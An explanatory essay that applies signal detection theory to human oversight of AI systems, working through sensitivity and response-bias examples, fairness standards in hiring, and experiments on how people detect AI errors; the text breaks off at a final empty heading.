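# Human oversight of AI as signal detection: the account of Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker

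## What does it mean to treat human oversight as signal detection?

Human oversight of AI is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can notice problems and step in, to reduce the risks of using it. A recruiter who checks an AI's ranking of applicants before inviting anyone is an overseer, and so is a radiologist who reviews the scans that an AI has marked as normal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes human oversight as a centerpiece of global efforts to regulate government algorithms. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, either because they are used in areas it lists, such as hiring or law enforcement, or because they fall under its product safety rules.

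The rules give much less detail about what makes oversight work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. That is a sensible definition of success, but it gives a hospital little guidance on how to set up oversight. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for a general audience, calls the AI Act's way of mandating oversight "at best, empirically naïve", because there is little evidence that overseers reduce risk as the Act expects them to.

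Markus Langer, a professor of work and organisational psychology at the University of Freiburg, and Nadine Schlicker, of the University of Marburg, are psychologists who study how people work with AI. Kevin Baum is a philosopher and computer scientist who was at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence when the three published their paper. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, to how an overseer decides whether something is wrong with an AI's output.

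### From reducing risk to detecting errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker first argue that reliable error detection is crucial for effective oversight. They define oversight as effective if it reliably reduces the risks that otherwise come with using an AI system. Some of those risks arise from inaccuracy, as when a classifier puts a case in the wrong category, and others are ethical, as when outputs are unfair. Langer and colleagues use "error" to cover both. The implicit step in their argument is that an overseer who corrects individual outputs has to tell the faulty ones from the rest.

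An overseer could remove the risk of AI errors without detecting any by rejecting every output, but then the organisation would in effect have switched the system off. An overseer who rejected a random tenth of the outputs would remove about a tenth of the errors, but also about a tenth of the sound outputs, which is unlikely to be what legislators intended.

Oversight on a longer time scale is a more serious test of the signal detection account. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, describes developers who watch for a gradual decline in a model's performance and then retrain it. They don't have to catch any particular faulty output, but they still need detection because they have to notice the decline, even though what they detect is a trend.

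Detection, then, looks necessary for any oversight that leaves the system running. It is not sufficient. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a paper that Baum and Langer co-wrote, start from the same goal of reducing risk and arrive at four conditions that an overseer must meet:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone with a broken stop button.
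- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose an action and carry it through. A person who supervises a fleet of driverless cars may lose self-control simply because the job is so dull that the mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist in charge of a university admissions system who deliberately overrides outputs that rank people of color highly.

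They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, though each is a matter of degree. Error detection is only part of epistemic access, since an overseer may spot a faulty output without knowing which remedy would help.

An overseer can see a fault and still not correct it. In-Mind describes a hospital doctor who reviews an AI's treatment plans but has no authority to change them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, discuss this predicament as a "double bind" of responsibility and authority, in which the operator has a duty but lacks the power to fulfil it. Other overseers have the power to intervene but are reluctant to use it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates but is also supposed to prevent unfairness. These duties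 conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite extra candidates who look weaker on paper. They also suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand for lack of a good explanation.

It can be hard to tell in practice whether an overseer failed to see an error or failed to act on it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They received AI recommendations that got steadily worse, with 90% right in the first block of ten, then 60%, then 50%, then none. Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. The unaided classifications of these 24 people were about as accurate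 at the end as at the beginning. But in the last block, where every recommendation was wrong and the display also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, only 52% of their final answers were right. This was lower than their unaided accuracy, so some of them had the right answer and changed it.

Those participants had certainly noticed a disagreement, but it is unclear whether they detected the error. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves more readily than the machine. When asked afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants volunteered that the system had become less reliable. Simply sorting people into those who saw the error and those who missed it doesn't describe such a case well. It helps to ask separately how good a person's evidence of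 a fault is and how much evidence that person wants before reporting one.

### How signal detection theory works

Signal detection theory makes this separation. It goes back to the nineteenth century, when Gustav Fechner, a pioneer of experimental psychology, proposed that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it because of random noise in the nervous system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who compares weights of 18 and 20 grams many times. They will occasionally pick the lighter one as the heavier, and may do so because it really felt heavier that time rather than because they were guessing. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, analysed how observers detected light signals against a uniformly lit background, and psychologists have since applied the theory to memory, medical diagnosis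 and jury verdicts.

In oversight, each output leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, list cues that can raise it, such as an output that breaks a rule of the field or conflicts with an outside benchmark. A plot of how often each degree of suspicion occurs gives two bell curves, one for sound outputs and one for faulty outputs. The curve for faulty outputs lies further to the right, since they look more suspicious on average, but the two curves overlap because some faulty outputs look fine and some sound ones look odd.

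Somewhere along this scale the overseer sets a threshold and reports every output that exceeds it. Four outcomes are possible. When an output is faulty, a report is a hit and silence is a miss. When an output is sound, a report is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. (The vocabulary takes some getting used to, because the "signal" is the thing nobody wants.)

As long as the curves overlap, no threshold avoids both misses and false alarms. A liberal overseer sets a low threshold and reports a fault on little evidence, which leads to many hits but also many false alarms. A conservative overseer reports a fault only on strong evidence, which leads to few false alarms but more misses. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap between the curves.

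Two proportions are enough to measure all this. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the overseer reports. From these come the two measures of the theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Likewise, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

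The first measure, sensitivity or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Machine-learning engineers use the word "sensitivity" differently, for the hit rate alone, which ignores false alarms. The second measure, response bias or c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive for conservative overseers and negative for liberal ones.

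The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width especially doubtful, and simple yes-or-no reports are not enough to test it. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold, so it no longer measures sensitivity alone.

### Two overseers with equal sensitivity

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are inaccurate. The base rate, or the share of outputs that are inaccurate, is 10%. Two overseers each review all 1,000. Overseer A catches 80 of the inaccurate outputs and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 accurate ones. Overseer B catches 90 and wrongly flags 180.

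| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 180 |
| Correct rejections | 810 | 720 |
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.12 | 1.28 − (−0.84) ≈ 2.12 |
| c | −½(0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.22 | −½(1.28 − 0.84) ≈ −0.22 |

A and B discriminate equally well. For both, the peaks of the curves lie 2.12 standard deviations apart, so the midpoint is 1.06 above the peak for sound outputs. A's threshold is slightly above that midpoint, at 1.28, and B's is slightly below it, at 0.84. B therefore gets ten more hits than A, but also ninety more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do. If a manager wants A to miss fewer errors and can accept more false alarms, asking A to report on weaker evidence is enough, even if A's ability to discriminate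 stays the same.

The usual ways of scoring overseers would obscure this. Accuracy, for example, is the share of all outputs that an overseer judges correctly. A gets 890 out of 1,000 right and B gets 810, so A seems better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. But an overseer who never reports anything would get all 900 sound outputs right and score 90%, higher than both. Accuracy also depends on the base rate. If half of the outputs were faulty and the overseers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, A and B would each score 85%, and accuracy would no longer show any difference between them.

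Counting overrides is no better. A reports 170 outputs and catches 80 of the 100 errors, but someone who reported 170 outputs at random would have the same count and catch only about 17. In this example, the hit rate alone misleads in the opposite direction from accuracy, because it makes B look like the better judge.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that an AI's recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required, but found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people who worked with the recommendations and people who worked without AI.

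Confusing sensitivity with response bias can lead an organisation to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in response bias, although it looks like eye fatigue, and the remedies that work for it would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. They also report that radiologists in the 1940s sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray, which disturbed the profession until it emerged that the radiologists' different thresholds partly explained the disagreement.

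The formula for d′ will often fail for overseers of a good system, because they see few errors and may catch them all. If an overseer catches five out of five, the hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to each of the totals of faulty and sound outputs. The hit rate then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or about 0.92, and d′ can be calculated.

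These calculations require somebody to know which 100 outputs were inaccurate, and often somebody does, at least eventually. A biopsy shows whether the AI was right about the tumor, and the heart sounds in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues came from a dataset that recorded the correct classification. This is why Langer and colleagues call the application to inaccuracy straightforward. Sometimes the information is incomplete. An employer sees how the people it hired perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, though better records or a trial period could supply some of the missing facts about performance. With unfairness, however, someone has to choose a fairness standard before anyone can count hits and misses.

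## How can an overseer detect unfairness when people disagree about what is fair?

Langer and colleagues extend signal detection theory from inaccuracy to unfairness, provided that someone first chooses a fairness standard, the rule for deciding whether an output is fair. An output is inaccurate if it conflicts with a fact, such as a biopsy result, but unfair if it conflicts with a norm. People who agree on every fact about a ranking of job applicants may still disagree about whether the ranking is fair.

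### One ranking, two verdicts

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company. An AI system scores them on relevant experience and a skills test, and the company plans to interview the 40 men and 30 women who score at least 70. The system does not use gender, and applicants with similar experience and test results get similar scores. The men have more experience on average, perhaps because fewer of them have taken time off to raise children.

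Whether the ranking is fair depends on the standard. It meets the standard of similar treatment, which here means only that similar applicants must get similar scores. Another standard requires equal selection rates across groups, within some tolerance. Under the 80% rule, for example, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The ranking fails this rule because the women's rate is 0.30 and the men's is 0.40, a ratio of 75%.

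| | Similar treatment | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the ranking | Fair | Unfair |
| Overseer reports it | False alarm | Hit |
| Overseer lets it through | Correct rejection | Miss |

The choice of fairness standard can change how well an overseer scores at detecting unfairness. For example, she might review 100 such rankings and report 50 as unfair. Fifty of the rankings violate equal selection rates, and she reports 40 of those and 10 of the other 50, so her hit rate is 0.8, her false-alarm rate is 0.2, and her d′ is about 1.68. Only 20 of the rankings violate similar treatment, and she reports 10 of those and 40 of the other 80, so by that standard both rates are 0.5 and her d′ is 0.

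The overseer is quite good at detecting what she considers unfair, but a manager who scored her by similar treatment would conclude that she cannot detect unfairness at all, and might send her for training. A low d′ for unfairness can therefore mean that the overseer perceives poorly or that she disagrees with whoever set the standard, and more practice at spotting faults would not resolve a disagreement.

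### What the overseer has to see

A recruiter can compare one applicant's score of 64 with the applicant's experience, but she cannot tell from that score that the system selects 40% of men and 30% of women. Each of the 200 scores may look reasonable on its own, because the disparity is in the ranking as a whole. An overseer who is supposed to enforce equal selection rates needs to see the rate for each group.

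Even then, a single small shortlist is weak evidence that a system tends to favour men. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the shortlist fails the 80% rule, because the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal.

Suppose an overseer must distinguish a system that selects 40% of men and 30% of women in the long run from one that selects 35% of each. With ten applicants of each gender, the gap between the two selection rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.21. The first system's expected gap of 0.10 is about half of that, so an overseer who judges by the gap in a single shortlist can reach a d′ of at most about 0.5, however attentive she is. The maximum rises to about 1.5 with 100 applicants of each gender and about 4.7 with 1,000. Waiting for more data makes detection easier but harms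 the applicants whom the system turns down in the meantime.

It can be just as hard to tell from a single score whether an AI treats similar people similarly. *Taming the AI Monster* (Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024), which Langer co-wrote, describes a hypothetical university employee called Unica, who oversees an AI that scores PhD applicants on their last university's ranking, their grade average and a test score. Unica rejects applicants below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the scoring. To tell whether the AI has treated an applicant unfairly, she needs to know how it would have scored someone similar, and no such person may have applied that year.

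Baum and colleagues propose software that invents the missing comparisons. It searches for hypothetical applicants who closely resemble the real one but get a very different score. The test is whether the AI, P, satisfies this condition for a real applicant i and every possible applicant i′:

d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′))

Here d_in measures how different the two applicants are, d_out measures how far apart their scores are, and f gives the largest acceptable gap in scores for a given difference between applicants. Suppose f allows a gap of five points between applicants who differ only by 0.1 in grade average. If Unica's applicant gets 61 and an otherwise identical hypothetical applicant with a grade average 0.1 higher gets 75, the AI has failed the test and the software can alert her.

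The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had earlier defined the acceptable gap as a fixed multiple of the difference between applicants. Baum and colleagues allow other functions, so a university can tolerate a small jump between two nearly identical applicants without tolerating equally steep increases over a wider range.

They call the combination of d_in, d_out and f a "fairness contract", and someone has to write it. Similar treatment is a single standard only once someone has decided what counts as similar. The software cannot decide, for instance, whether a degree from a less prestigious university makes an applicant relevantly different.

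### Is there a true answer to detect?

Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a law professor at the University of Hagen, ask in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) how anyone could prove in a legal dispute that an overseer had relied too much on an AI. They argue that calling the overseer's decision biased requires knowing the "unbiased true outcome", which is difficult or even impossible for many oversight tasks.

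Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. The provider of an AI system adopts the 80% rule as its test of fairness. An overseer at the company that uses the system finds selection rates of 0.30 for women and 0.40 for men, and judges the process fair. By the provider's standard she has missed an error, because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's statistics don't bind her. The AI Act expects oversight to protect fundamental rights, so she would have to consider EU non-discrimination law instead, which has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. The provider, the company, the legislature and the courts may therefore each define fairness differently.

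Legal outcomes are even harder to assess because there is no equivalent of the biopsy that can confirm a medical diagnosis. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is through another legal procedure.

An organisation can answer part of this objection by choosing its standard openly. Scoring reports with signal detection theory requires a fixed standard, but the calculation works whether or not that standard is morally correct. If the organisation announces its standard in advance and keeps the underlying data, a critic can rescore the same reports against a different one. This gives two values of d′, like the 1.68 and 0 for the earlier overseer, and people can argue about which one matters.

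Signal detection theory cannot determine which standard is right, so an overseer with a high d′ may be applying a bad rule accurately. A numerical rule also handles justified exceptions poorly. Baum and colleagues understand discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases similarly, without a justifying reason. They think the search for such reasons largely cannot be formalised, so they want a human to review what their software flags. But if the organisation scores that human by the same formula as the software, it will record a miss every time she accepts a disparity for a good reason.

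One way around this would be to judge the overseer's reports against the verdict of a panel that has studied the full case. A report would then be a hit if the panel also found the output unfair. In court cases, an appeal could play a similar role. Such a standard could take context into account, but d′ would then measure how well the overseer predicts the panel's verdict, and the panel could be wrong.

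The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who claims to measure how well overseers detect unfairness as such. It is much weaker against Langer and colleagues, whose account includes choosing a standard of fairness. It is still useful to measure whether overseers can apply a given standard, because they may well fail even when everyone accepts it.

### How people apply a standard they have learned

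Psychologists were treating discrimination as a signal long before anyone applied the idea to AI oversight. In *Appraisals of Prejudice and Discrimination*, a 1998 book chapter, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Janet Swim argued that the consequences of overlooking discrimination and of wrongly alleging it affect how readily people report it. The chapter was influential, but according to *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (2026), by Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, researchers went on using signal detection theory only as a way of thinking. Most experiments presented a few scenarios, often just one, and rarely included decisions that showed no sign of discrimination, which are needed to calculate a false-alarm rate.

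Jakob and colleagues ran five studies with about 1,700 online participants to measure sensitivity and response bias separately. In their Bias Detection Task, participants reviewed decisions about pay raises made by a fictional panel of human supervisors. The studies are therefore evidence about detecting discrimination by people, and only indirectly about overseeing AI.

Participants first learned a merit standard by trial and error. They saw an employee's three performance scores, predicted whether the panel would grant a raise, and then saw its decision. The hidden rule was that employees deserved a raise if their mean score was above 3.5. Once participants had predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly, they learned that there had been complaints about bias. They then reviewed 256 more decisions, all close calls, and flagged those that might be biased. This time they also saw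 each employee's name and an AI-generated portrait. Jakob and colleagues counted a flag as a hit if the decision broke the merit standard.

In the first study, which had 247 participants, the panel unjustly denied raises to 32 women and unjustly granted them to 32 men. The average d′ was 1.66 and the average c was 0.15, which corresponds to catching about 75% of the unjust decisions and flagging about 16% of the just ones.

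Harm had a large effect on response bias. Participants needed less evidence to flag a denied raise than a granted one, with thresholds differing by 0.52 standard deviations. At the average sensitivity, this means they would catch about 83% of unjust denials but only 66% of unjust raises, and would wrongly flag 24% of just denials and 11% of just raises. The threshold difference was 0.24 when Jakob and colleagues repeated the study with 245 new participants, and 0.41 in a third study with 487. Harm had a much smaller effect on sensitivity, which was not significant in the first study. In the third, d′ was 0.07 higher for denials.

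Prototypes, meaning shared expectations about who discriminates against whom, also shifted response bias. Participants were more inclined to flag a decision when the panel had denied a raise to a woman or granted one to a man. This effect was about 0.10 when the panel favoured men, about 0.04 when its unjust decisions affected both genders equally, and close to zero among the 242 participants who saw a panel that favoured women. Participants had apparently learned something from the panel's pattern without giving up their prior expectations. The third study found no sign that prototypes affected sensitivity.

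In the fourth study, 240 people reviewed decisions that assigned employees to one of two equally respected departments. Neither assignment was more harmful, and neither matched a familiar pattern of discrimination. Both effects on response bias almost disappeared.

The fifth study is the most relevant to fairness standards. Jakob and colleagues removed the panel and asked 243 participants to decide on the raises themselves. When in doubt, participants tended to grant the raise, and this tendency was strong enough to explain the effect of harm. People who had learned the rule apparently applied it generously, so denials clashed with their own view of what the employee deserved more often than raises did. The effect of prototypes was no longer significant, which suggests that it arises later, when people ask whether gender explains an outcome they already consider unjust. Jakob and colleagues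 are cautious about separating these two steps, because doing so assumes that people judge merit the same way whether or not they also have to look for bias.

This complicates the advice to choose a standard and then measure the overseer against it. Everyone in these studies had learned the same simple rule, but a shift in how they applied it still appeared in the data as response bias. A company that saw its overseers flag too many rejections might tell them to demand stronger evidence of discrimination, when they were flagging more because they had a more generous idea of who deserved the job.

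Detection was also easier in one respect than it would be for many overseers, because participants could check each decision against three scores and never had to find a disparity across a group. In the third study, unjust decisions counted as signals even though they had no overall connection with gender, so a hit meant noticing a departure from merit, whatever its cause. People may also expect an AI to discriminate in quite different ways than a panel of supervisors does.

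### Overseers who choose between applicants

The largest of these experiments on AI and professional overseers comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. They had already presented the study in a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

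The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

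The team chose that definition of fairness after first trying software for correcting bias, which did not give satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. The team therefore left both out of the fair models, but kept income and education. If these differ between men and women, a model that doesn't use gender can still select the two groups at different rates, and it would then not count as fair under a definition that requires equal selection rates.

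Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 had recommendations from a generic one. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well or repaid more.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change the outcome, because the professionals somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. Their own stated preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with AI as without it.

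The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The results support this for the kind of oversight tested. They do not show whether the overseers had low sensitivity or a conservative response bias, because the experiment asked them only to choose between applicants, not to report faulty recommendations. An overseer who rejected the AI's recommendation may have thought it unfair, or may have been more impressed by the other applicant's interview.

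To separate the two measures, the researchers would have had to decide which recommendations were faulty and ask participants to flag them. They could, for example, have classed a recommendation as faulty if leaving out gender and nationality would have reversed it. They could then have counted hits and false alarms.

Detection may not have been the main problem. The researchers had told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade, for example with two minus signs next to a woman's gender. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Some of the professionals who followed a discriminatory recommendation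 may have noticed what the AI was doing but not considered it unfair, or not thought it was their job to object.

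## What changes an overseer's ability to detect errors or readiness to report them?

An employer who wants recruiters to catch more unfair recommendations needs to know whether the recruiters miss the unfairness or notice it but don't report it. Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity, response bias or both when people look for unfairness.

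Roughly, a factor should change sensitivity if it changes the evidence that reaches the overseer or how well she can use it. It should change response bias if it changes how many errors she expects or what a report would cost her. For a recruiter who checks an AI's rankings, the predictions might look like this:

| Group | Example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task | She has less time for each ranking | Lower sensitivity |
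| Task | She must justify every report in writing | Higher c, so fewer reports |
| System | The screen shows selection rates for men and women | Higher sensitivity to unequal rates |
| System | The AI's recommendation appears before she has read the applications | A threshold that shifts with the recommendation, and lower sensitivity if she then reads less carefully |
| Person | She knows the job well | Higher sensitivity |
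| Person | She believes software is more objective than people | Higher c |

A single factor may affect both an overseer's ability to detect errors and her readiness to report them. A recruiter short of time will probably be worse at telling errors from correct outputs, but she may also start to report anything that looks odd, or nothing at all. Only experiments that record both hits and false alarms can separate these effects, as Jakob and colleagues' experiments did for discrimination by people.

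### How a recommendation shifts the threshold

Robinson and Sorkin argued in 1985 that someone who works with a warning system should use two thresholds, a low one when the alarm sounds and a high one when it is silent. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured how closely people follow this advice.

They asked 60 students to inspect rectangles that stood for factory products. Defective products were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed whether an automated classifier considered the product defective. The best distance between the two thresholds, in standard deviations, is

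gap = ln(odds of a defect after red ÷ odds of a defect after green) ÷ d′

where d′ is the inspector's own sensitivity without the light. With the weaker of two classifiers, 60% of the products marked red were defective, and so were 23% of those marked green. The odds are therefore 1.5 and 0.30, a ratio of about 5, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.6. An inspector with a d′ of 1 should set her thresholds 1.6 standard deviations apart. One with a d′ of 2.3 needs a gap of only 0.7, because her own evidence is better. The costs of misses and false alarms move both thresholds equally, so they drop out of the formula.

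| Inspector's own d′ | Classifier's d′ | Best gap | Average actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

On average the students moved their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough in three of the four conditions. The shortfall was largest when poor inspectors worked with the good classifier. Together they reached a d′ of 2.0, while the classifier alone reached 2.3, so these students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability.

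The signal in this experiment was a defective product, whereas for an overseer it is an error by the AI, but we can restate the results in those terms. An inspector who needs strong evidence to call a product defective after a green light, and very little after a red one, will seldom contradict the classifier, which makes her conservative about reporting its errors. The students kept their two thresholds too close together, so as overseers they were too liberal and contradicted the good classifier more often than its record justified.

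This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar pattern in ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they rejected 80% of the wrong advice but adopted only 34% of the correct advice.

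If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, the hit rate (H) is 0.80 and the false alarm rate (F) is 0.66. The resulting d′ of about 0.43 indicates poor sensitivity, and the c of about −0.63 indicates a liberal bias, here toward rejecting advice. These are rough values from pooled averages, and they cover only the cases in which person and AI disagreed. Results from Berger and colleagues' own signal detection model also suggest that people are not good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and that they follow too little advice overall.

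### Same sensitivity, different threshold

Benk and Miller tested whether interface design changes the threshold. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked without AI. Three groups received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third could explore alternative interpretations. The fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

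The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′, but all three groups with a recommendation needed less evidence than people without AI to decide that a theme was present. Their criterion, c, was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with the explanation and 0.21 with the alternative interpretations. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation differed from people without AI by 0.09, which was not significant. The largest shift came with the explanation, although designers often add explanations to help people scrutinise an AI.

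The result supports the claim that a system can change response bias without measurably changing sensitivity. It bears on AI oversight only indirectly, because the signal was a theme in a word puzzle and not an error by the AI. Someone with a low threshold for reporting a theme is more likely to accept an AI's false report of one, and so miss the error. But the same person is more likely to contradict an AI that wrongly reports no theme. An average over both kinds of recommendation therefore doesn't show whether people became better or worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

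The study could also have missed a modest difference in d′ between designs. Each participant made ten judgments with feedback and ten without, which gives a noisy estimate of individual sensitivity.

Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their threshold, c, did not differ, as one would expect if expertise improves the use of evidence. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the threshold shift as novices. The result does not establish this, because experts and novices could have the same average threshold and still react differently to a recommendation. The participants were also lay people with varying knowledge of the task, not professional overseers.

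### Making errors easier to see

In *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022), a team from Göttingen and Dresden, directly measured how well people detect AI errors. They asked 187 people, most of them students, to play recruiters checking information that an AI had copied from five CVs. The AI had got either 5 or 20 of the 50 entries wrong.

Some participants saw a screen that used colours and lines to link each entry to its source in the CV and showed how certain the AI was. They found 93% of the errors, compared with 88% for the others. Participants found a smaller share of the errors when errors were rare (88%) than when they were common (94%). Showing the entries in small batches made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to help when errors were rare (91% found, compared with 84%).

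Links to the source should raise sensitivity, because they make it easier to compare an entry with the original. But Braun and colleagues counted only hits, so the design may have made people better at telling wrong entries from correct ones or just more willing to report. The display also showed low certainty only for entries that were wrong, which few real systems could do. If an AI gave a wrong entry high certainty, the certainty display would not help the overseer notice the error.

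The lower detection rate for rare errors is just as ambiguous. Braun and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to distinguish when there are only a few among many correct entries, and that an accurate AI encourages automation bias. But someone who has found few errors so far may also want more evidence before reporting the next one, which would be a change in response bias.

Marvin Böhmker (formerly Marvin Braun) and three of the same colleagues followed this up with two online experiments on a similar task, reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (Böhmker, Greve and colleagues, 2023). They varied what participants learned before checking, and then how the screen presented information during checking. Both changes significantly affected error detection. This directly supports the prediction that a system's design affects how many of its errors people catch, at least for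 errors that an overseer can find by comparing two texts.

### When the AI gets worse

Physicians who listen to a heart sound have no correct original to compare it with. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% as the share of correct AI recommendations fell from 90% to zero. Few mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and only 37.5% reported it even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

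Requiring participants to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation brought no overall benefit, although the researchers had expected it to keep them engaged and help them become better at overriding bad advice. In the last block, participants who classified first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

The main analysis compares accuracy and does not separate d′ from c. The two can't be separated in the last block, because every recommendation there was wrong. Participants could answer only normal or abnormal, so each correct answer was also an override, and the 58% accuracy is a hit rate. There is no false-alarm rate because there were no correct recommendations to reject.

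Falling accuracy also does not show that the participants became worse overseers. Suppose they had rejected 58% of wrong recommendations and 16% of correct ones throughout. Their accuracy would have been 81% in the first block (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.58) and 58% in the last. The same figures could therefore arise because the AI got worse, without any change in the participants' sensitivity or threshold. An overseer who noticed the decline should have become more ready to override the AI.

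Schlicker and colleagues had told all participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, and they suspect that this led people to overestimate it. A warning might reduce such overestimation. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), from Paderborn University, describes four experiments in which 131 people classified images, first alone and then with AI advice that got worse for a while. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the AI generally performed well despite some errors, and warned another to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

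The cautious group gained slightly less from the AI, with an average increase in d′ of 0.85 instead of 0.89. Here d′ measures how well people classified the images, not how well they spotted AI errors. The cautious group benefited less from correct advice, and wrong advice harmed them about as much as it harmed the others. They accepted the advice no less often than the others, which suggests that a single warning at the start did little to make people readier to disagree.

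### Who made the error, and who is checking

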